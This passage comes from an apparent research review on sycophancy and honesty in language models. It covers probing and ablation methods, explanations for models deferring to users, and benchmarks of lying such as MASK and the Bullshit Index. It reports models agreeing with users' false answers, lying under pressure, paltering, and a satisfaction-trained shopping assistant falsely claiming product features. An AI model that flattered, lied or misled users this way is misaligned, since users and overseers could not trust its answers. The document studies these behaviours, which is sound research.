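The short-path result is modest, and the comparison gives the probe an advantage because the researchers trained it on labelled examples, while the margin is an untrained difference between two logits. A decoder trained on all the model's output scores might close part of the gap.

Another of their results shows why the training matters. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The margin nearly always ranked the conclusions backwards, so reversing it would give 0.97. The answer scores contained the information, but it was attached to the wrong letters. Studies of sycophancy that use lettered options could have the same problem.

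The threshold explanation may also fit Qwen3-8B, the model in Pandey's study whose activations distinguished right claims from wrong ones although its replies didn't. A large constant preference for "yes" or "true" could produce this pattern. One test is to compare the gap between the model's scores for the two replies when the user's opinion is right and when it is wrong. If the gap separated right opinions from wrong ones as well as a probe did, a different cutoff would make the replies distinguish them too. Such a preference needn't come from training a model to please people. Villuri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already strongly favored YES.

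### Information that is present but unused

A probe can detect a property that has no effect on the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, in runs where the prompt tells the model to answer factual questions falsely. The study uses a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. It ranks the features by how closely each one's direction aligns with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each one affects the model's preference for "True" over "False".

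The rankings have little in common. Only 2 of the top 16 features appear in both, and only 22 of the top 200. The researchers next removed sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how often the answer flipped:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
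| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as far as the features high in both rankings did, but flipped half as many answers. The third row helps explain this. A feature may point exactly in the probe's direction and still contribute little because it is rarely active.

However, the probe was reading something relevant, since removing its whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The contrast was also weaker when the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. In that test, features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, while an equal number ranked highly only by the probe flipped 8.5%. The study shows that a probe can combine features the model relies on with features it barely uses, so an effect from the whole direction doesn't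 show that the model relies on every part of it.

Flipping a model's answer doesn't necessarily correct it. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Ablation can also mislead when it changes nothing. *Refit the Probe* argues that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether a model's answer depends on the information. Suppose two numbers in an activation both encode helium. Projecting out the first leaves the second, so the answer stays the same even though it depends on this information. A new probe trained after the ablation would reveal the problem, because it would still detect helium.

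### How patching, steering and ablation can mislead

When a patch from the plain run restores helium, the patch may have supplied the answer. Steering experiments have the same weakness if researchers choose the direction by looking at the answer key. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the difference in Pythia-1.4B. They pushed the model's activations away from its wrong answer and toward a target, which was either the correct answer or whatever answer a probe had read from the activations:

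| Stage of training | Errors | Repaired with the correct answer as target | Repaired with the probe's answer as target | Repaired with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Step 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At the earlier stage, steering toward the known correct answer repaired 80% of the errors, while steering toward the probe's answer repaired only 19%. The 80% figure mainly shows that researchers can push the model to an answer they already know. For claims about suppressed knowledge, the 19% figure is the relevant one because it depends on information in the model's own activations.

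Counting only repaired errors also leaves out the correct answers that steering makes wrong. At step 8,000, steering toward the probe's answer repaired 56 errors but lowered accuracy across all 400 questions from 25.5% to 23.8%, so it must have made about 60 of the 102 correct answers wrong. The same procedure gave a much more convincing result by the end of training, when it raised overall accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

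Ablation can understate a component's importance when other components compensate for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of helium and a later head adds 1, but the later head adds 3 when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the total only from 4 to 3. If the researchers hold the later head at its original output of 1 during the ablation, the total falls to 1, which reveals the first head's full contribution of 3. The same method could test Pandey's suggestion that other components replace the ablated heads in Llama-3.1-70B. He found it impractical to patch heads one by one in models of 32 billion parameters or more, so his head rankings at that size lack the causal check he made in smaller models.

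Self-repair could also make a model seem to have suppressed more than it did. If the answer returns to helium after researchers silence an opinion head, later heads may be responding to an input that never occurs in a normal run, in which case the ablation would have partly produced the recovered answer.

Interventions can put a model into states it wouldn't reach by itself. Setting a head's output to zero may do this, while replacing it with an average usually disturbs the model less. The choice matters because the two methods gave opposite impressions of Pandey's shared heads in Qwen3-8B. Ravulapalli and Chadha added vectors half as long as the activation, which is a large change, although random vectors of the same length corrected few errors.

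*Decodability is Not Causality* includes two useful checks against this. Ablating the features high in both rankings removed only 5.7% of the activation's length on average, and the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. But a model that answered "False" to everything would also pass the second check. A stricter version for sycophancy would test whether the intervention leaves the model's handling of plain questions, correct user opinions and unrelated text largely unchanged.

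### Readable information and belief

A probe that passes all these tests has found information about the correct answer that the model uses. Saying that the model believes the answer is helium while telling the user it is hydrogen is a stronger claim. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined probes that earlier researchers had proposed for reading a model's beliefs. They retrained one type on LLaMA-30B, using true and false statements about several subjects, and tested it on a subject left out of the training. When that subject was scientific facts, the probe was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer.

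Negating the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", lowered the probes' accuracy to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Training the probes on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised it only to between 53% and 60%. The probes seem to have responded largely to the content of a sentence, whether or not it contained "not". They had passed the test on a new subject, so testing on held-out topics can't replace other checks.

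Newer probes can do better. The truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*, built with a method that accounts for negation, separated true from false statements, including negated ones, with an AUROC of 0.98. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) raise a more general objection in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Researchers have to train and test probes on settled facts, where truth coincides with properties such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. Adding negations doesn't separate truth from these properties. A probe that finds helium in the opinion run might therefore be detecting what a textbook would say. Including common misconceptions would help separate truth from popularity, though not from scientific acceptance.

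"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to some degree. Accuracy means that the answers decoded from the representation are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence means that those answers stay consistent across rewordings and logical combinations, so a high score for "the answer is helium" should go with a low score for "the answer isn't helium". Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Use means that the model draws on the representation, in a way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output.

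Existing work on sycophancy raises doubts about uniformity. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely detected sycophantic answers. The model may still have had the relevant knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly because it makes a representation useful to researchers, and they accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation that a general lie detector could read.

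Use is hard to test because a belief doesn't determine behaviour by itself. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs would help a model whether it aims to deceive or to tell the truth. If a model agrees with users regardless of what it represents as correct, strengthening its representation of helium might not change its reply. A better test would look for effects elsewhere, such as a change in how many protons the model says the element has when another user asks.

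Their criteria also apply only to a single moment and don't specify how a model's beliefs should change when the prompt supplies new information during a conversation. This matters for the opinion run, because the user's remark might have changed what the model represents as correct instead of making it withhold an answer.

Levinstein and Herrmann disagree with critics who reject all talk of belief because, in the critics' view, language models learn only to predict the next word. They argue that this confuses the goal of training with the means a system develops to reach it. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the claims that models are "merely stochastic parrots" and that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain their behaviour. These replies make it reasonable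 to look for beliefs, but they don't show that any particular probe has found one.

Lie detectors are also limited because a model can deceive someone without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could do this reliably. When a user insists on hydrogen, for example, a model could mislead them by replying that hydrogen is the most abundant element in the universe. That statement is true, so a probe that looks for false statements could miss the deception.

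### How the main studies fare

Each of the main studies passes some of these checks and falls short on at least one. Several weren't designed to show that the correct answer survives, so a shortfall isn't always a flaw in the study.

| Study | Checks it passes | Shortfalls, including what the paper doesn't report |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Track the scores of all four options; patch in both directions | Patching so close to the output nearly guarantees the result. Not reported: separate curves for known questions that flipped |
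| Chen and colleagues | Compare probes with shuffled labels; separate the opinion from the answer's letter with a label-swapped run; ablate opinion heads with little loss on plain questions | The label-swapped run can't detect "helium" without its letter. Not reported: ablation of the heads involved in pushback |
| Pandey | Tests probes on a second task; patches single heads in three models, where effects in the two tasks correlate at 0.49 to 0.93 | Head rankings mix trials that end in agreement with trials that don't. Not reported: screening for known questions |
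| Joswin and colleagues | Apply linear and nonlinear probes to flipped questions | On correctly answered plain questions, the correct letter is also the coming answer. Not reported: the position the probes read, and whether their training data included wrong answers |
| Ying and colleagues | Test probes on other kinds of statement; compare agreement with right and wrong experts | The model's confidence may differ between the two cases; steering has only small effects |
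| Sun and colleagues | Patch attention separately from the rest of a head's output; test the routing feature against random directions | The probe may recognise the option the passage favours instead of the correct one |
| Duszenko and colleagues | Compare probes with word counts | The probe has a clear lead in only one of four models |

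## Approval-seeking, character-playing and prediction from context as explanations

A complete map of the heads and layers that turn "helium" into "hydrogen" would not explain why a model gives the user's remark so much weight. There are three main explanations. Training on human ratings may have made the model favor agreement over accuracy. The model may be playing a character who defers to people. Or it may treat the user's answer as evidence about the right answer, with no aim to please anyone. In the first two cases, the model could write (B) while still representing helium as correct, which would be suppressed knowledge. In the third, it may no longer represent helium as the better answer.

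### Approval-seeking

The approval-seeking explanation is that people who rate responses sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, developers train a reward model on those ratings, and the assistant learns to write what the reward model scores highly. Sharma's preference data fit this explanation, as does the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, whose training rewarded responses that users gave a thumbs-up.

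A small bias among raters can have a large effect. Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in the ideal case the result is

log-odds of agreeing after training = log-odds before + (reward for agreeing − reward for disagreeing) / β

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that raters pick the agreeing reply 56% of the time, which is about as strong as the effect of any single feature in Sharma's data. A reward model that learned this exactly would score that reply 0.24 higher, which is the logarithm of 0.56/0.44. With a β of 0.1, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 74% of the time afterwards.

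But raters also reward accuracy. If they notice that the agreeing reply is wrong, it can earn less reward than one that disagrees, and training then reduces agreement. So the approval account doesn't imply that preference training always makes models more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the evidence for such an increase is mostly observational and often doesn't show whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

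The approval-seeking account may mean only that ratings pushed the weights toward agreement during training. It may also mean that the trained model now pursues approval, in which case the model should agree less when the user won't see the answer.

### Character-playing

A base model learns from text by many people with conflicting beliefs, so it can predict a document better if it infers what the author believes. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models do this in a limited sense. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest describing a chat model as playing a character, so that we can talk about the character's beliefs without attributing them to the model. On this view, a model answering the helium question is continuing a conversation between a person who believes (B) and an obliging assistant, who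 would often agree.

This character could come from the sample replies that a model imitates early in post-training, rather than from ratings. That would fit the finding by Yang and colleagues that models were about as sycophantic after the imitation stage as they were at the end of training.

There is some evidence that the role a model plays affects how much it agrees. When Kelkar and colleagues pushed Qwen3-32B's activations toward the role of a Skeptic, agreement fell almost as much as it did with a vector built for sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) makes a much broader comparison, with 13 models responding to 4,950 opinion prompts both as a generic assistant and as each of 275 characters. This design can show whether models agree more when playing agreeable characters, but not that the default assistant is such a character. Most questions of opinion also have no correct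 answer for a model to suppress.

Ying and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", so a true statement broke the role and counted as the lie. A probe that tracked truth should have scored near 0 at detecting these lies, and one that tracked departures from the role should have scored near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, about the same as on sycophantic answers. Playing a character can therefore disturb the usual internal signs of truth about as much as sycophancy does, although the two failures may have different causes.

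### Prediction from context

In the simplest version of the prediction-from-context explanation, a model trained to continue text should assign a higher probability to an answer already stated in the context, because text that states an answer often goes on to rely on it. In a more demanding version, the model treats the claim as testimony, and the probability shifts more when the speaker seems more reliable. Shapira and colleagues defend a similar view. They call the general process in-context updating and regard sycophancy as a case where an unsupported claim gets too much weight.

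False sums help distinguish the two versions. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested models on false claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When no user opinion was given, all but the smallest model rejected the claims nearly 100% of the time, but the models tended to accept the claims when the user agreed with them. No speaker is reliable enough to make that sum credible, so these models can't have been weighing testimony sensibly. They may have been continuing the text to match the user's opinion, though approval-seeking and character-playing would also explain the result.

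### What each explanation predicts

| | Approval-seeking | Character-playing | Prediction from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Little agreement, since no one has rated them | Depends on the characters the text suggests | They follow stated answers |
| A third person's opinion | Weaker than the user's | Weaker, if the character serves the user | As strong as the person seems reliable |
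| An expert source against the user | The user wins | Depends on whom the character respects | The expert wins |
| A claim with no user behind it | Little effect | Little effect, unless the character trusts documents | Much the same effect as other claims |
| Preference training | Changes agreement with users in the direction raters reward | Makes the character more or less deferential | Not needed, but may change the weight of all claims |

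Many predictions in the character column are conditional, which is the character-playing account's main weakness. Almost any result fits some character, so the account makes firm predictions only if researchers describe the character before they see the results.

### Base models follow opinions but resist pushback

Three of the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Pythia-6.9B, appear to be base models, although the paper doesn't label them that way. Like the other four, they agreed with the user's wrong answer far more often than the 25% expected from random guessing, and they agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe". Neither effect therefore requires training on human ratings. Documents may support their narrator's beliefs more often than those of someone they mention, which would explain the stronger effect of "I believe" without assuming that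 the models seek approval. But the three models may have known few of the answers, so their agreement provides little evidence about suppressed knowledge.

The results differ when a user challenges an answer without naming an alternative. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that base models largely kept their answers under this kind of challenge, except on one set of two-option questions. Every post-trained version gave up its answers more often than its base model did, regardless of how certain the model was at first. Running the base models in the chat format and the post-trained models in the plain format neither created nor removed the behaviour. The chat format alone is therefore not enough to produce a deferential assistant character, and if such a character exists, post-training must have put it in the weights.

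*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also found that base models held their position better after a user disagreed, but its base models tended to repeat the same output from turn to turn in debates, which can look like firmness. It found no clear difference between base and post-trained models on questions containing a false assumption. The evidence on stated opinions is also mixed. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) reported that some models without additional fine-tuning tended to disagree with the views users expressed.

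*Locating Sycophancy* concludes that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins, which fits the finding by Chen, Ying and colleagues that Llama uses largely different heads to respond to stated opinions and to pushback. For stated opinions, prediction from context explains the initial effect, which post-training can then strengthen, as it seems to have done with Llama's opinion heads. For pushback, approval-seeking and character-playing are better candidates, because the behaviour mostly appears after the training that could produce them. *Locating Sycophancy* measures the model's preference from the logits of the answer letters, so the results might differ for longer replies.

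Two other results on post-training fit all three explanations, so they don't help us choose among them. Pandey compared released models and found that post-training had lowered sycophancy in one pair and raised it in another. Raters may have rewarded different things, the assistant character may have become more or less deferential, or the weight of claims in the prompt may have changed. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moves sycophantic answers away from ordinary falsehoods. The model may treat agreement as a separate goal or as part of a role, or it may no longer represent the user's answer as false.

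### Claims that don't come from the user

Shapira and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions that each had answered correctly, attributing the same wrong answer to different sources. Credible external sources, such as experts and textbooks, swayed the models far more often than the user's belief did, though the user had more influence than a neutral third party. When the user and a credible source named different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

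The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate (the stated accuracies were 20%, 50% and 90%). They followed a lookup tool's result especially often, but most models followed a user who merely reported the tool's result nearly as often. These results count against explanations in which the user's approval matters most. They don't rule out character-playing, because a character who respects expertise would behave the same way.

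Text that doesn't come from a user can also influence a model's answer. Sun and colleagues found that paragraphs planted in web documents acted through the same kind of decision heads as persuasive passages. This evidence is limited because those heads choose among options generally, so almost any influence on the choice might pass through them. The planted paragraphs also told the model what to pick, so it may have been obeying an instruction rather than accepting a claim. Hu and Qu's experiment provides more direct evidence. Repeated wrong answers changed more of the models' answers when no speaker was named than when the speakers were labeled "Person 1" and "Person 2".

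If one general process explains both behaviors, models that follow users more often should also follow credible sources more often. Shapira and colleagues tested this on a mix of questions. The models had first answered half of them wrongly, and for those the prompt suggested the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5's rates were 78% and 98%. Opus might just be less likely to change its answers, but the same link appeared within single models. System prompts against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made models follow credible sources less often. Across the frontier models, the reduction in following users and the reduction in following sources had a correlation of 0.87.

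The researchers then checked whether the two behaviours rely on the same weights. They repeated the selection they had made for sycophantic answers, using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the selection for sycophancy with fresh examples. The two behaviours therefore rely on some of the same weights, but other weights may be specific to users.

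Removing the original weights also reduced sycophancy under forms of pressure that the selection hadn't used, including appeals to what the user wanted. This result fits the evidence account less well, because a user's wish for an answer to be true is not evidence that it is. This part of the behaviour looks more like accommodation.

### Whether it matters who sees the answer

A model that is currently seeking the user's approval should have less reason to agree when the user won't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's wrong belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both.

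This could have happened because the models ignored the instructions. To check, the researchers asked the models who would receive the answer and added a small game to the task. Choosing RELAY earned points only if the user received the response, while SAFE earned a fixed number of points regardless. In two of the four versions, the better choice depended on the audience, so a model had to use that information to play well. The researchers report that the models understood the instructions and used them where they mattered.

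This is the best evidence against approval-seeking as a present goal, at least for factual questions. It doesn't count against the claim about training history, since a habit learned from ratings could persist when nobody is watching. The design also has a weakness, because telling the models in both conditions that only correctness counted may have reduced any pull toward pleasing the user before the audience could make a difference.

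Audience may matter more where there is no settled answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent evaluations of moral conflicts and unpopular opinions with what they told the user. The replies to the user were more agreeable or noncommittal. But a character who is tactful in conversation would produce the same gap, because replying to a person is a different kind of writing from giving a verdict. A private reply, written as if to the user but sent only to a grader, would separate tact from approval-seeking.

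### When deference to a user is reasonable

Someone else's opinion can be good evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much it should count. For the helium question,

new odds of hydrogen against helium = old odds × P(user names hydrogen if hydrogen is right) / P(user names hydrogen if helium is right)

If the user is right with probability r and spreads errors evenly over the three wrong options, the final fraction is 3r / (1 − r). It equals 7 if the user is right 70% of the time. A model that assigns helium 18 times the probability of hydrogen should then lower that ratio to about 2.6 and still answer helium. It should switch to hydrogen only if the user is right more than about 86% of the time.

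A physician might pass that threshold on a medical question. Some of the agreement with a board-certified physician that Joswin and colleagues observed may therefore have been reasonable, even though the hint was always wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. A user's opinion deserves more weight on matters the user can observe and the model can't, such as the user's symptoms or what their program printed. It deserves less when it comes from the same sources the model learned from, because it adds little independent evidence.

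The same reasoning applies to "Are you sure?" If users challenge 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a challenge triples the odds that the answer is wrong. A model that was 95% confident should drop to 86% and keep its answer. Models don't follow this standard closely. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes them as overconfident in their first choices and underconfident when criticised. In its experiments, a model stuck to its original answer more when that answer was visible. This effect disappeared when the researchers said the answer came from a different model of similar size. The model then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Favouring its own answer would make sense for a model playing a consistent character or predicting the text of a consistent speaker, but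 an impartial judge of evidence would have little reason to do so.

### Separating the user's influence from the opinion's

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to measure how much of a shift in a model's estimate comes from an opinion itself and how much from the fact that the user holds it. They asked models to estimate how likely it was that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that an action was acceptable in a given culture. Each prompt contained no opinion, the opinion of a person with a common first name, or the same opinion stated by the user. The table applies the average shifts they found to an estimate that starts at 50%.

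| Model | With a third person's opinion | With the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

In GPT-4o-mini, about four fifths of the shift (in log-odds) also occurs when a third person replaces the user, while the two small Llama models respond only to the user. The mix of causes may therefore differ between models. Atwell and colleagues call the additional effect of the user "definitive proof" of an outsized influence, which is too strong, because the user might reasonably count for more than an unknown person with no stated connection to the question. It would help if the prompt made the third person as knowledgeable as the user.

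They also test whether sycophancy makes a model's estimates less consistent with Bayes' rule. They ask the model for its initial estimate and for how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur, then calculate what its final estimate should be. The user's opinion moved Llama-3.2-3B's final estimates further from this value, raising the typical error from 0.293 to 0.330, but moved GPT-4o-mini's slightly closer, lowering the error from 0.197 to 0.184.

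Atwell and colleagues explain that an opinion does harm when a model was already updating too much and can help when it was updating too little. The claim about harm is true by construction, because they count only cases where the estimate was already too high and the opinion raised it further. Their standard also gives the opinion no weight as evidence, because it is calculated from the other evidence alone. It can show that the opinion moved the estimate, but not that a rational agent would have ignored the opinion.

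As a remedy, they tried training Llama-3.2-1B on its own most Bayes-consistent estimates. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds, while the effect of a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The training seems to have taught the model to treat the user more like any other source, without making it hard to sway. With another method of eliciting the estimates, the total effect of the user's opinion even increased.

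### How the explanations can hold together

The three explanations conflict only if each is taken to be complete. Pretraining could give a model the ability to use claims in its context. Imitation could then teach it how an assistant responds to people, and ratings could adjust how much that assistant defers. Pretraining would then explain why some attention heads carry a user's opinion, post-training would affect how strongly they do so, and "the assistant defers" would describe the resulting behaviour.

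*Locating Sycophancy* supports one part of this. It found that post-training left the relative weights of different sources about the same as in the base model, but widened the range of their effects. We would expect this if post-training had mainly amplified an existing response to context. If it had installed a new goal of pleasing users, the user's weight should have risen relative to other sources.

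Amplification alone doesn't explain why models give in to pushback, since base models show little of this behavior. On the combined account, I would expect the imitation stage to matter most here, but ratings could have the same effect, and comparing a base model with its finished version can't separate the two. Flattery may need another explanation. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the weights behind factual sycophancy also support excessive praise or the validation of a user's moral views.

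### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would separate what the user believes from what the user wants. On a question whose correct answer is (D), the user could say, "I think it's (B), but I'd win a prize if it were (C)." A model that treats the user's opinion as evidence should move toward B, and one that seeks approval should move at least partly toward C. To test character-playing, the researchers would assign the model a role in advance, either an obliging assistant or a strict examiner, and predict that only the obliging assistant moves toward C. A control prompt that mentions B and C without endorsing either would show how much of the movement comes from naming the letters.

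Researchers could run each version both with the user as the audience and with only a grader, this time without announcing that correctness is all that counts. In another version, the claim about B would appear in a document that no user endorses. They should use questions that the model reliably answers correctly, and measure the change in log-odds for each letter, since the log-odds can shift a lot without changing the model's answer.

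To find out what training contributes, researchers could save a base model after the imitation stage, then train three copies of it, rewarding one for agreeing with users, one for accuracy and one at random. If ratings teach a model to please users, the copy rewarded for agreement should follow users more than before but follow documents about as much. If ratings make a model give more weight to context in general, that copy should follow documents more too. Asking the saved model "Are you sure?" after it answers would show whether it gave way before anyone had rated its answers.

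## What a model's agreement says about its honesty

Someone who states a claim and asks a model "Am I correct?" needs to know how strongly a "yes" indicates that the claim is true. Whatever causes the model to agree, that depends on how often it agrees with true claims and how often it agrees with false ones.

### What a "yes" adds

Take a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Once the model has agreed with it,

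P(claim is true) = a / (a + f)

where a is the share of true claims the model agrees with and f is the share of false ones. Assume that a is 95%. If f is 63.7%, the average that Wang and colleagues found, the result is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.637), or about 60%. The model's "yes" has raised the probability by only ten points.

| Agreement with false claims | Claim is true, after a "yes" | Claim is false, after an objection |
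|---|---|---|
| 63.7% | 60% | 88% |
| 39% | 71% | 92% |
| 3.5% | 96% | 95% |

These rates come from different tests, so the table only illustrates the effect. Wang's figure is an average for seven small models on multiple-choice exam questions, while Pandey's 39% and 3.5% are for Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B on trivia. The 95% is an assumption.

The last column shows that objections are informative even when agreement isn't, because a model that agrees too readily seldom objects to a true claim. The probability that a claim is true after a "yes" also depends on how often the user's claims are true. If 80% of them are, a "yes" from the most agreeable model in the table raises the probability to 86%. Users can avoid much of the problem by asking the question without proposing an answer.

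These figures don't measure honesty. Two models could both agree with 39% of false claims, even if one would reject all of those claims had no user endorsed them and the other would accept them anyway because it doesn't know they're false. A "yes" from either model would be equally weak evidence that a claim is true. But if half the claims were true, 29% of the first model's agreements would contradict the answers it gives when no user has endorsed the claim, though these contradictions wouldn't necessarily be dishonest. None of the second model's agreements would contradict its other answers.

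### Lying, indifference and a change of mind

A model that answers helium in the plain run and hydrogen in the opinion run might be lying, indifferent to the truth, or sincerely persuaded. Each possibility needs different internal evidence:

| | Answer represented as correct in the opinion run | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Helium | The reply serves to make the user believe hydrogen, for example because it changes when nobody would be misled |
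| Indifference | Either, or neither | Changing what the model represents as correct leaves the reply the same |
| Change of mind | Hydrogen | The model also relies on hydrogen elsewhere, for example when it gives the number of protons |

No experiment has yet shown that a model meets the conditions for lying in the helium case. Researchers haven't shown that the correct answer can still be read inside a model when it gives in to a stated opinion. Shapira and colleagues also found that models shifted their answers about as much when only a grader would see the reply.

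The line between lying and indifference also depends on the definition. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, take their term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They measure this indifference with a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether the model claims the statement is true (1) or false (0). A sincere speaker has an r near 1, and a systematic liar has an r near −1. Both have an index near 0, because a liar's claims also depend on what the liar believes. The index is near 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs.

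Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Statements it claims are true | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The last row shows a weakness in the index. This model's claims depend entirely on its probabilities, but it has a low threshold for calling something true. A higher index can therefore reflect a lower threshold instead of greater indifference. The index is undefined for a model that says "yes" to everything, because the correlation requires at least one "yes" and one "no".

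### A shopping assistant trained to satisfy customers

Liang and colleagues tested what happens to a model's claims when training rewards immediate user satisfaction. In their experiment, an assistant helps a customer who wants a certain product feature. The researchers varied whether the assistant's private information said that the cheapest product had the feature, said that it lacked it, or didn't mention it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature:

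| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

This experiment gives both rates used in the earlier formula. If a product is equally likely to have or lack the feature, the probability that it has the feature when the assistant says it does falls from 88% before training to 59% afterwards.

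The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. They found that the trained model made claims much more often, even when it gave them a low probability. That is consistent with indifference to the truth, but also with a lower threshold for making claims. The trained model still made the positive claim more often when that claim was true, so its information still had some effect on what it said.

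The researchers measure "internal belief" by the probability that the model gives to an answer when asked a multiple-choice question, not by its activations. Like the plain run, this shows what the model can output in another context, not what it represented while it was talking to the customer. These false claims also aren't sycophantic agreement, because the customer hadn't claimed that the product had the feature. They show how training for satisfaction can weaken the link between a model's information and its claims, which could affect agreement too.

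Liang and colleagues also studied paltering, which is using true statements to mislead, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risks. In a regression on how well customers' choices served them, the estimated effect of paltering went from −0.49 before training to −0.89 after it. But paltering is hard to label. Human raters who judged replies for paltering and three other kinds of misleading language agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance.

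### Comparing statements with beliefs under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that contradicts one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. By this definition, a yes-man is lying if he thinks the answer is helium but says hydrogen to please his boss. By Liang's measure, he may just be indifferent to the truth, because he would have said hydrogen whatever he thought.

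For each of 1,500 scenarios, the researchers establish a model's belief by asking it a neutral question three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two related questions. They treat a model whose answers conflict as having no belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. A second language model identifies what the first model claimed about the fact in its belief answers and in its reply, and a program compares the two. This automated method agreed with human labels in 86.4% of the 150 cases the researchers checked.

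*The MASK Benchmark* reports that the models tested in early 2025 often lied. Among ten leading models, the rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). A post with the same title, announcing the benchmark, claims only that honesty doesn't improve with scale. It notes that other versions of the honesty score weaken the negative correlation.

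Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its reply had been true. Its answers matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as honest or lying. This supports the labels, but these answers are also outputs, and the model could have retrieved the fact again when asked instead of reporting what it had represented during the original reply.

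MASK is a better test of lying than of sycophantic agreement. It excludes prompts that mention new evidence or might otherwise change a model's belief, and the user's remark in the helium case may have that effect. MASK also builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios without checking whether the model has it. Some prompts ask the model to say something false, so it can fail by following instructions.

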